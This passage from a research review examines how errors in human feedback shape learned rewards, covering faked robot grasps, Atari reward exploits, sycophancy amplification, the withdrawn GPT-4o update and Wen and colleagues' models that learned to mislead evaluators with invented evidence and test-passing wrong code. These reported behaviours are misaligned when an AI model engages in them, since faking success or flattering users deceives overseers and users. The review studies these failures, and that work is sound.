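Regret is harder to use than partial return because the learner must estimate how well the van could do from each cell under each reward it tries. Knox and colleagues approximated this with a library of policies prepared for 70 random rewards, from which they removed any policy that was best under the true prices. Preparing such a library is easy on a small grid but may be difficult for a robot. The method can also do worse when answers aren't based on regret. In simulations, assuming regret when answers were based on partial return gave worse results than assuming partial return when answers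 were based on regret.

### Labels that contradict a benchmark's reward

Researchers often evaluate learning methods on existing datasets of human comparisons for a standard task. Yang and colleagues checked two such datasets against the task's own reward. Both use Adroit, a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a target position. The human choices contradicted the task's reward in 60% of the comparisons in one dataset (pen-human) and 55% in the other (pen-cloned). Yang and colleagues describe these labels as exceptionally noisy.

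Random error can't easily explain an error rate above 50%. If some evaluators guess and the rest follow the reward, the guessers are wrong half the time, so the overall rate stays below 50%. Chance could push it a little higher in a small sample. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50 to 70% for the first dataset and from 45 to 65% for the second. With 500, both intervals would lie above 50%. Unless the datasets are small, either the evaluators made systematic errors or they were judging something other than the benchmark's reward. A mix-up in storing the labels would also produce such figures.

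The delivery study makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose the benchmark gives more reward at each step the closer the pen is to its target. A clip in which the pen is already near the target and the hand does nothing useful then gets more reward than one in which the hand skilfully turns the pen from a bad position to a fairly good one. An evaluator who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second clip, and the check counts this as a contradiction, even though the evaluator made no mistake and only judged the short clips by a different standard from the benchmark's.

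One might hope to decide the matter by looking at the policies trained on these labels. If the labels mostly pointed away from the benchmark's reward, such policies should do badly on it. Two of three methods did well:

| Method | Pen-human | Pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| LiRE | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 70.2 | 89.0 |

Yang and colleagues attribute LiRE's low scores to its need for clips that appear in several comparisons, rather than to the labels. The high scores of the other two are hard to reconcile with either explanation, because a policy trained on labels that contradict a reward should not score well on that reward, whatever the reason for the contradiction.

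The recordings probably account for much of the policy scores. All three methods learn from fixed recordings of the hand, and a policy trained that way can score well even with a bad reward, as in the tests by Rajaram and colleagues. Yang and colleagues chose other tasks for their main experiments to avoid this problem, which researchers call the "survival instinct". Their settings for the pen tasks also include a term for imitating the recordings. The policy scores are therefore weak evidence about the labels.

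They also tried to reproduce the effect of the bad labels by randomly flipping simulated answers in four tasks for a four-legged robot (running, walking, standing and jumping). As the flip rate approached 50%, every method got worse and their own method lost some of its advantage. They concluded that the quality of the human labels limits their results on the pen tasks. But as the rate approaches 50%, random flips only imitate evaluators whose answers carry less and less information. If 60% of answers were flipped, they would be informative again, because a learner could reverse them all and agree with the reward 60% of the time. A more direct test would be to ask the evaluators what they were looking for, or to explain the benchmark's reward to new evaluators and see whether the contradictions disappear.

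### Why one person's answers change

Some people may have no settled standard, although the discussion so far has assumed that each evaluator has one, right or wrong. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion while answering. Their own evidence concerns scores for text, not comparisons of trajectories.

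Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's answers, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request to a chatbot would be, from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, mostly because the content gave no reason to hold one. In another 14, they thought the person had weighed the same considerations differently each time. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

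These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent and depend on the researchers' judgement of what the person was thinking. The PluriHarms figures give a better idea of how common the problem is. For three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to one for maximising its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The person may have reacted to the wording, or may have seen a difference in purpose that the researchers did not.

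People who were more consistent than the median also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the less consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If the inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, excluding them shouldn't shift the average this way. But part of the effect may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out the less consistent people would produce a better reward model. Such people would be hard to screen out in advance, because age, politics, personality and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

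How far this applies to robots or games is uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one of two concrete outputs is clearly better, as is surely the case when one shows a van hitting a sheep. Their examples are more like the harder comparisons, such as two clumsy backflips with different faults, where an evaluator might decide on the spot whether height or landing matters more.

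They also list presentation order among the things that shift answers. For pairs of clips, the simplest form of this error is a habit of favouring the one on the left. If a program assigns the sides at random, the habit favours no particular behaviour and does limited harm. Like other random errors, it shrinks the gap that the learner infers between the clips without reversing it. Suppose clip A is better by 2 and the habit adds 1 to whichever clip is on the left. Evaluators choose A with probability σ(3) = 0.95 when it is on the left and σ(1) = 0.73 when it is on the right. The average is 0.84, from which the learner infers a gap of 1.67.

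People may also answer differently because they know that a machine will learn from their answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything. The experiments involved choices about payouts of $1 to $6, not text or trajectories. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU Arts & Sciences, where Kool works. Participants who believed that their choices would train an AI were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything.

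Treiman and colleagues interpret this as people changing their behaviour to instil desired routines in the AI. They have weaker evidence for this motive than for the change itself. WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons, and quotes Kool as saying the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The change also persisted, which fits a habit at least as well as a plan to train the AI.

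An AI trained on these choices would learn a stronger preference for fairness than the same people show when they are not training an AI. The learned reward would be misspecified for an AI meant to predict how people play, but it might be right for one that acts on their behalf, if people want it to behave better than they usually do.

### When an answer counts as an error

Asking the same question twice can reveal some errors even when nobody knows the intended reward. If an evaluator has a fixed preference but reverses it at random with probability ε, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A flip rate of 10% therefore produces contradictions in 18% of repeated questions, and a researcher can use the contradiction rate to calculate the flip rate. This works only if the evaluator doesn't remember the first answer, and a striking clip may be easier to remember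 than a routine one.

Repeating a comparison can't reveal a systematic error, because an evaluator who always overrates finished-looking work gives the same wrong answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every consistency check. To detect such errors, researchers need an independent standard for the right answer. The only standard for the pen datasets is the benchmark's reward, which may not be what the evaluators had in mind, and the ultimatum game had no correct answers.

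Knox and colleagues knew the right answers in the delivery study because they had taught participants the goal. They describe this as a common research design, in which people are taught a measure of success, or given an incentive to care about it, and the algorithm has to recover it from their answers. An error in such a study is a failure to apply someone else's goal. People who judge a backflip use their own idea of a good one, and researchers ask them because nobody has managed to write that idea down.

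## Trained systems that learned their evaluators' errors

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's comparisons of short video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is the behaviour that the theory of partial observability calls deceptive inflation. It probably came about as follows:

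1. The video showed the scene from one angle, with little to indicate depth, so a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it.
2. Evaluators saw a clip of the hand in front of the object next to a clip of the hand off to one side, and preferred the one that looked like a grasp.
3. The learned reward therefore gave a high score to covering the object from the camera's position.
4. Reinforcement learning found that this pose was easier to reach than a real grasp.

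A learned reward can favor fake grasps even if the evaluators didn't prefer them to real ones. If evaluators can't tell the two apart, they choose each half the time, and the learned reward scores both equally. Suppose both score 1 and a failed attempt scores 0. A policy that achieves a real grasp in three out of ten attempts averages 0.3, while one that fakes a grasp every time averages 1.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. This supports the diagnosis, since the lines changed what evaluators could see. But OpenAI published no comparisons from this experiment, so it is unknown how often evaluators mistook the pose for a grasp. The learner could also have arrived at the pose from correct answers. Early in training, the hand is usually nowhere near the object, and evaluators are right to prefer clips in which it comes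 closer. Those answers also fit a reward for covering the object in the picture, and clearer comparisons later on would have corrected that reward just as they would have corrected one learned from mistaken answers.

### Atari games

Games with a score make it easier to separate evaluators' errors from the learner's. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained policies for nine games, using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a simulated evaluator compared the clips using the game's score. In others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared them, under instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. When training fails with the simulated evaluator, either the reward model doesn't fit the answers or the policy doesn't maximise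 the reward. With people, training can also fail because they make mistakes or have a different idea of good play from the game's designers.

Human answers led to better play than simulated ones only in Beamrider. In most games the results were similar, but human answers led to clearly worse play in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

| Game | Faulty behaviour | Source of answers | Likely cause |
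|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, Breakout | Sometimes drops the ball to get an easy hit at the restart | People | They valued hitting the ball above scoring |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Plays passively | People | They penalised deaths, which the score does not, and made some mistakes |
| Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Exploits loopholes while the score collapses | Apparently simulated | The reward model received no new comparisons |
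| Seaquest | Never resurfaces | Both | The training set-up made dying cheap, and comparisons conveyed the size of rewards poorly |

Ibarz and colleagues found that the human evaluator, apparently trying to help, preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These answers created "reward pits", in which the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring. A similar habit of rewarding progress had improved play in Enduro in 2017.

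Ibarz and colleagues tested how much plain mistakes mattered by making the simulated evaluator give wrong answers at various rates. People had made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons. Simulated mistakes at those rates had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes and the penalty for dying both contributed to the failure in that game, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

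In Pong and Breakout, the evidence points more clearly to the evaluators' priorities, since the same procedure worked better with simulated answers and occasional mistakes did little harm. However, the researchers had only one human-trained reward model per game. The clips' length may also have contributed. A 1.7-second clip can show a hit without showing the point it leads to, so evaluators who followed their instructions might well have rewarded the hit.

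The loopholes appeared when Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score plummeted. The learned rewards were less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, and a policy can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. Persistent exploitation occurred only with these frozen models. When comparisons continued during training, evaluators could mark down an exploit once it became common. These failures came from the reward learning, as did those in the experiments by Tien and colleagues, where the labels were correct.

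The cause of one earlier failure remains unknown. Christiano and colleagues could not train a policy to get past the first level of Q\*bert with human comparisons, although training with simulated comparisons eventually worked nearly as well as training on the game's own score. They suggested that short clips of this game may be confusing. In 2018, people judging Q\*bert missed small differences, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, but the reward learned from their answers followed the score well over longer periods. Confusion could therefore explain the 2017 failure, though nobody tested whether it did.

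### Agreement and length in chatbots

Conversations have no score, so researchers look for the same preference in evaluators' answers, in the reward model and in the trained chatbot. They have most closely studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. In the human preference data they examined, evaluators tended to favour responses that matched the user's views over accurate ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that agreement still made a response more likely to be preferred after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

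These findings connect a preference in the data with a behaviour in the trained systems, but don't prove that one caused the other. A language model may already have learned to agree with people from the text it was trained to imitate, before any evaluator compared its answers. Shapira and colleagues describe most of the evidence on this question as observational. *Semantic Reward Collapse* proposes, as a candidate mechanism, that evaluators mark an answer down both for being wrong and for being socially uncomfortable, and that the reward then mixes the two.

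The evidence on length has a similar gap. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment with a reward model learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The language model trained on that reward wrote longer answers of lower quality. The paper also cites research in which people approved flawed but verbose answers, so the voters may have mistaken length for quality. But they may also have voted correctly for thorough answers that happened to be long, and the reward model may have learned from those votes to score length itself, just as the reaching arm's reward came to favour fast joints.

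### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after it learned from an imperfect reward. They used two small language models with seven billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and gave arguments for its answers, and the other wrote Python programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct in both tasks.

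For the questions, the researchers trained with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

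| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

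The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Instead, the arguments had become harder to fault. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics.

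The programming experiment shows the causal chain most clearly, although its reward did not come from human comparisons. In a pilot study, people tested each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated more closely with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

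Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. Because the reward reproduced people's habit of testing too little, training produced programs that fooled people who tested that way. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but the evaluator's tests caught only the earlier one.

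For the question-answering model, Wen and colleagues can't separate the evaluators' mistakes from the reward model's. They did rule out reinforcement learning itself as the cause, because models trained on true correctness instead gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. Something in the imperfect rewards was therefore responsible, but it might have been a feature that the reward model had learned from correct judgements. The researchers also didn't vary the evaluators' skill, and the size of the effect in these small models isn't a reliable estimate for current ones.

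Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied the broader fault of making statements without regard for the truth, including empty rhetoric and selective statements that are literally true but misleading. They found that such statements became significantly more common after RLHF. This is what one would expect if evaluators reward pleasing or confident answers, but comparing models before and after training can't show which of the evaluators' judgments were wrong.

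### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They assume that training finds the best compromise between a high learned reward and staying close to the original model. The probability of an answer y after training is then proportional to

original probability of y × exp(β r(y))

where r is the learned reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards it. Suppose evaluators choose an agreeing answer over a correction 62% of the time, which gives agreement an advantage of 0.5 in the reward. If the original model agrees with the mistake in 20% of its answers, the rate rises to 29% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 4. A model that never agreed with the mistake would not start to, because there would be nothing to amplify.

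Because real answers differ in how convincing they are, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. When β is small, this means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model, that happens exactly when the log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correction are positive on average. Even if most evaluators prefer agreement on most pairs, its average reward can be lower, because a few strong preferences for the correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

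For example, suppose a model corrects the user half the time, always with the same answer, and otherwise picks at random among ten answers that agree with the user. Evaluators choose each of the first nine over the correction 55% of the time. They choose the tenth only 5% of the time because it is obviously wrong. If the correction has a reward of 0, the first nine have a reward of 0.20 each and the tenth has −2.94, so the agreeing answers average −0.11.

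| Training pressure β | Average of exp(βr), agreeing answers | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 49.8% |
| 1 | 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 2.455 | 71% |

Light training slightly reduces agreement, mainly by making the obvious mistake rarer. Heavier training nearly eliminates that mistake and then favours the nine persuasive answers over the correction. A model can therefore become sycophantic even when the average reward favours the truth. The same process could explain why the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments made fewer obvious errors and more convincing ones.

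Shapira and colleagues then looked for such rewards in practice. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer but say they were unsure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

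They next tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation. For each prompt, a model wrote N answers and the reward model picked the best. A larger N led to more sycophantic choices on prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and fewer on the other prompts. The gap had been measured on a different model's answers, so the result doesn't depend on reusing the same answers. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

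This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour. The step from evaluators to reward rests on the theory, since the researchers didn't test it by changing human answers and retraining a reward model. A reward model might also score a wrong answer higher because it can't identify the right one, rather than because it learned to reward agreement.

If the reward does favour agreement, a developer can subtract a penalty from every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. When agreeing answers have the higher average of exp(βr), it is

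penalty = (1/β) × log(average exp(βr) for agreement / average exp(βr) for corrections)

In the example with β = 5, the penalty is 0.18, which returns the rate of agreement to 50%. To apply the penalty, the developer must reliably detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and training may lead the model to answers that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this minimal penalty, though they cite earlier work in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy.

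### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term signs of user preference. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

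Each of these thumbs-up ratings concerns a single answer, so it also reflects who is rating and what they asked. In a comparison between two answers to the same question, the rater's general leniency cancels out. If people who want encouragement also rate generously, a reward model may attribute their high ratings to the encouraging tone, even if they would have rated a franker answer just as highly. This would be an error in the model's inference rather than in the users' ratings.

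The amplification result still applies, because it concerns how training uses a reward, regardless of how the reward was learned. The update also suggests another possible source of bias, because ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions, and someone with a mistaken belief may approve of an answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, than when someone else judges them.

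OpenAI's explanation fits the outcome, and OpenAI had access to the training data. But it made the diagnosis after the fact, and because the update combined several changes, the explanation doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Comparing versions of the update trained with and without the ratings would be a stronger test.

### Strain among evaluators

Paid evaluators may also share a bias because they share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. Unlike sycophancy, this preference wouldn't depend on whether the answer endorses the user's beliefs.

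Suppose evaluators who are not under strain choose such an answer with probability p, strain raises this by δ, and a fraction f of the answers come from people under strain. The overall probability is then

p + fδ

If p is 0.50, a fifth of the comparisons come from people under strain, and strain adds 0.15 to their probability of preferring the validating answer, the overall probability rises to 0.53. A reward model that fits this probability exactly scores the validating answer log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 higher than the other answer. Training multiplies the odds of the validating answer by exp(0.12β). This factor is 1.13 at β = 1. At β = 10 it is 3.3, which would turn an even split between the two answers into about 77% against 23%.

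Like other systematic errors, this shift doesn't average out, and it is harder to measure when evaluators share conditions. If 1,000 evaluators are in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the data contain about as much information as 48 independent answers. Estimating a probability near one half to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 independent answers, or about 22,000 with this much clustering.

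All these numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers handle disturbing material. Direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers is limited. Even if a chatbot were unusually validating towards distressed users, its developer might have intended this, or it might come from other training data or the developer's instructions to the chatbot.

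They propose to check whether validation is concentrated in replies to distressed users or equally common in replies to neutral questions. Their planned pilot would compare three public versions of one language model from successive stages of training. The pilot could show whether their measures of validation work, but not whether strain on evaluators caused any difference. Testing that would require records of individual evaluators' answers over time, or an experiment in which some evaluators work under more stressful conditions than others.

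## Other kinds of feedback, in theory and in simulation

Besides comparing trajectories, people can inform a learner by pushing a robot's arm onto a better path, demonstrating the task, describing what they want, or switching the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for interpreting all of these kinds of feedback, which also lets a learner combine them. Whether adding a second kind reduces the damage from mistaken comparisons depends mainly on whether the same mistakes affect it.

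### Feedback as a choice among options

In this scheme, a person who gives feedback picks one option from a set, and each option stands for some behaviour whose return the learner can work out. Let C be the set of options, and let R(c) be the return of the behaviour that option c stands for. The probability that the person picks c is

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The constant β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. With two trajectories and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

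| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's trajectory, smoothly bent by the push |
| Emergency stop | Press the button, or do nothing | Standing still from that moment on, or carrying on as planned |

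Suppose a robot can go around a rug for a return of 4, clip its edge for 2, or cross it for 0, and β = 1. Someone who compares the first two routes prefers going around with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Someone who demonstrates the task chooses among all three routes and goes around with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e⁰) = 0.87. Someone who sees the robot about to clip the edge, and can push it left, push it right or leave it alone, chooses among the same three outcomes, so they give the push that sends it around the rug with probability 0.87 too. If the robot is about to cross the rug and standing still has a return of 1, the person presses the stop button with probability σ(1) = 0.73.

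The demonstration is evidence that going around is better than both other routes, even though nobody showed the person a list of routes, whereas a comparison is evidence about only one pair.

Other kinds of feedback need more interpretation. A robot that never moves would literally obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted that would have said "Stay there". The formula accounts for this because it includes the instructions the person didn't give. Praise and punishment also mislead if taken as plain scores, since people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat punishment as a choice of the expected trajectory over the one the robot performed.

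The learner combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of feedback, and looks for the reward that makes the product large. This is valid only if the pieces are independent given the reward. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose which kind of feedback to ask for, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later, once the learner only had to refine its reward. They also warned that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

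### When the learner assumes the wrong options

In a comparison, the learner knows exactly which options the person had, but with most other kinds of feedback it has to guess. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

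Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer the flashy packet by 2 or the plain one by 2. With β = 1, one purchase of the flashy packet raises the robot's probability that the shopper prefers it to 88%, and three purchases raise it to 99.8%. The correct probability is still 50%, because a shopper who sees only one packet buys it whatever they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues measured the loss from assuming the wrong set of available paths in four simulated 20-by-20 grids, with a goal in one corner and patches of lava to avoid. A simulated person demonstrated the best available path. The learner then inferred a reward twice, once with the correct set of paths and once with a wrong one. The loss is the difference in true return between the two resulting policies, so a negative loss means the wrong assumption happened to help.

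| Paths the person could choose from | Was the best path among them? | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the learner assumed | Yes | 0.04 | not reported |
| Fewer than the learner assumed | Yes | −0.04 | not reported |
| Partly different ones | Yes | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Fewer than the learner assumed | No | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Partly different ones | No | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero in every row, since the wrong assumption often left the best policy unchanged. The first two rows mirror each other because the person demonstrates the same path with either set, as long as both sets contain the best path. Swapping the person's set with the learner's therefore swaps the two policies and reverses the sign of the loss, so the losses cancel if both situations are equally common.

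The large losses in the last row occur because the demonstrated path can be the worst of those the learner assumes were available. In one case, the person had only two paths to choose from, both long and running through lava, and chose the slightly less bad one. Every other path the learner assumed was available was shorter and touched less lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long paths through lava.

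Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers tend to assume too many options, which makes this worst case less likely. However, their example of a realistic bias shows that assuming too many can also do harm. They simulated a person who considered only paths that end at the goal, because people may take "goal" to mean "end". The best path under the true reward avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected that path, and the loss was 0.67. These tests cover only demonstrations, and the researchers drew the sets at random in all but this example.

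### When the learner assumes the wrong rationality

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) examines mistakes about β. With only comparisons and unlimited data, such a mistake is harmless. If the true β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, every fitted difference in reward is half its true size, which doesn't change how the reward ranks policies.

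When the learner combines two kinds of feedback, the same mistake can change which behaviour it ranks highest. Suppose a faster route is worth 2 and a more careful one is worth 3. The learner learns about speed from comparisons, which people answer with β = 1, and about care from corrections, which are noisier and have β = 0.5. If it assumes β = 1 for both, it infers 2 for speed and 1.5 for care, and so ranks the faster route higher.

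Too high a β also makes the learner overconfident when there is little data. Suppose a learner is deciding whether A is better than B by 2 or worse by 2, and six of ten answers favour A. The probability that A is better is 69% at β = 0.2 but 98% at β = 1. A channel with an inflated β can therefore outweigh the others because of a few accidental answers.

However, adjusting β cannot correct a systematic error. If evaluators choose the worse trajectory 73% of the time because it looks finished, the learner will score that trajectory higher at any positive β, and lowering β only widens the gap between the two fitted scores.

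### Combining channels whose errors differ

The earlier example with the finished-looking trajectory shows when a second kind of feedback helps. Trajectory A is better than B by 2, but evaluators overrate B by 3 when they compare the two, so even unlimited comparisons put B ahead by 1. Suppose people who see the robot produce B can also correct it to A or leave it unchanged. If B's finished look doesn't influence these corrections, the estimate from them puts A ahead by 2, which is its true lead. Averaging the two estimates with equal weight halves the error from 3 to 1.5 and puts A ahead by 0.5.

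| What corrections wrongly add to B | A's lead from comparisons | A's lead from corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

If people overrate the finished look as much when deciding whether to correct the robot as when comparing trajectories, combining the two kinds of feedback doesn't reduce the error. But if their corrections err by the same amount in the opposite direction, the average is exactly right, even though both kinds of feedback are badly wrong.

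Jeon and colleagues' formula combines individual answers rather than finished estimates, so the result also depends on how many answers of each kind there are. People choose A in 27% of comparisons and in 88% of error-free corrections. With equally many of each, they choose A 57% of the time overall, and the learner puts A ahead by 0.30. With 10,000 comparisons and 100 corrections, it puts A behind by 0.97. A comes out ahead only if at least 38% of the answers are corrections. Collecting more comparisons would therefore make this reward worse, although each one adds information in the statistical sense.

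The benefit of further channels depends on how strongly their errors are related. Suppose the errors of k channels average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The standard deviation of the error in their average is

3 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With four channels, the remaining error is 1.5 if the channels' errors are independent, 2.4 if their correlation is 0.5, and 3 if they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of channels would leave an error of 2.1.

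A second kind of feedback can also expose an error that it doesn't remove. A learner that fits comparisons and corrections separately estimates A's lead as −1 from the comparisons and 2 from the corrections. At least one of them must be wrong, but the answers alone don't show which. A learner that fits a single reward to all the answers treats the conflict as random error. An error common to both kinds of feedback produces no conflict to detect.

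Different kinds of feedback are likely to share errors that come from limits on what people can see. When the simulated hand only seemed to grasp an object, someone asked to correct it while watching through the same camera would presumably have left it where it was.

### Six channels in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the widest simulated test of different kinds of feedback, reported in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They generated six kinds of feedback for ten environments: six simulated walkers, runners and swimmers, one robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three driving tasks. The behaviour came from policies saved at 20 points during their training, so it ranged from clumsy to expert.

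| Channel | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, according to the segment's return under the true reward |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher return, leaving out close pairs |
| Demonstration | A segment performed by the best available expert policy |
| Correction | The original segment and a better one by an expert from the same starting state |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar states and actions |
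| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups. Metz and colleagues fitted reward models to ratings and descriptions by minimising the squared error between predicted and given scores. For the other kinds of feedback, they used the cross-entropy loss for comparisons, treating each demonstration as preferred to random behaviour. They then trained a policy on each learned reward, with five datasets and five random seeds, and published the results mainly as charts.

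Without added errors, comparisons had no general advantage over other kinds of feedback. In three environments, at least one kind of feedback produced policies that matched the expert policies, but in others, such as Ant and Swimmer, the policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually gave the best results, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer.

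Metz and colleagues then used a common scheme to add errors to the feedback. To each rating, they added a random amount from a bell curve whose width was a set fraction of the ten-point scale, cut off so that no rating left the scale. For descriptions, they scaled the errors in the same way to the range of rewards among the groups. For comparisons, they added errors to the underlying returns before the program picked the better segment, which mostly affected pairs with similar returns. For demonstrations, they added errors to the recorded states and actions in proportion to how much these normally vary.

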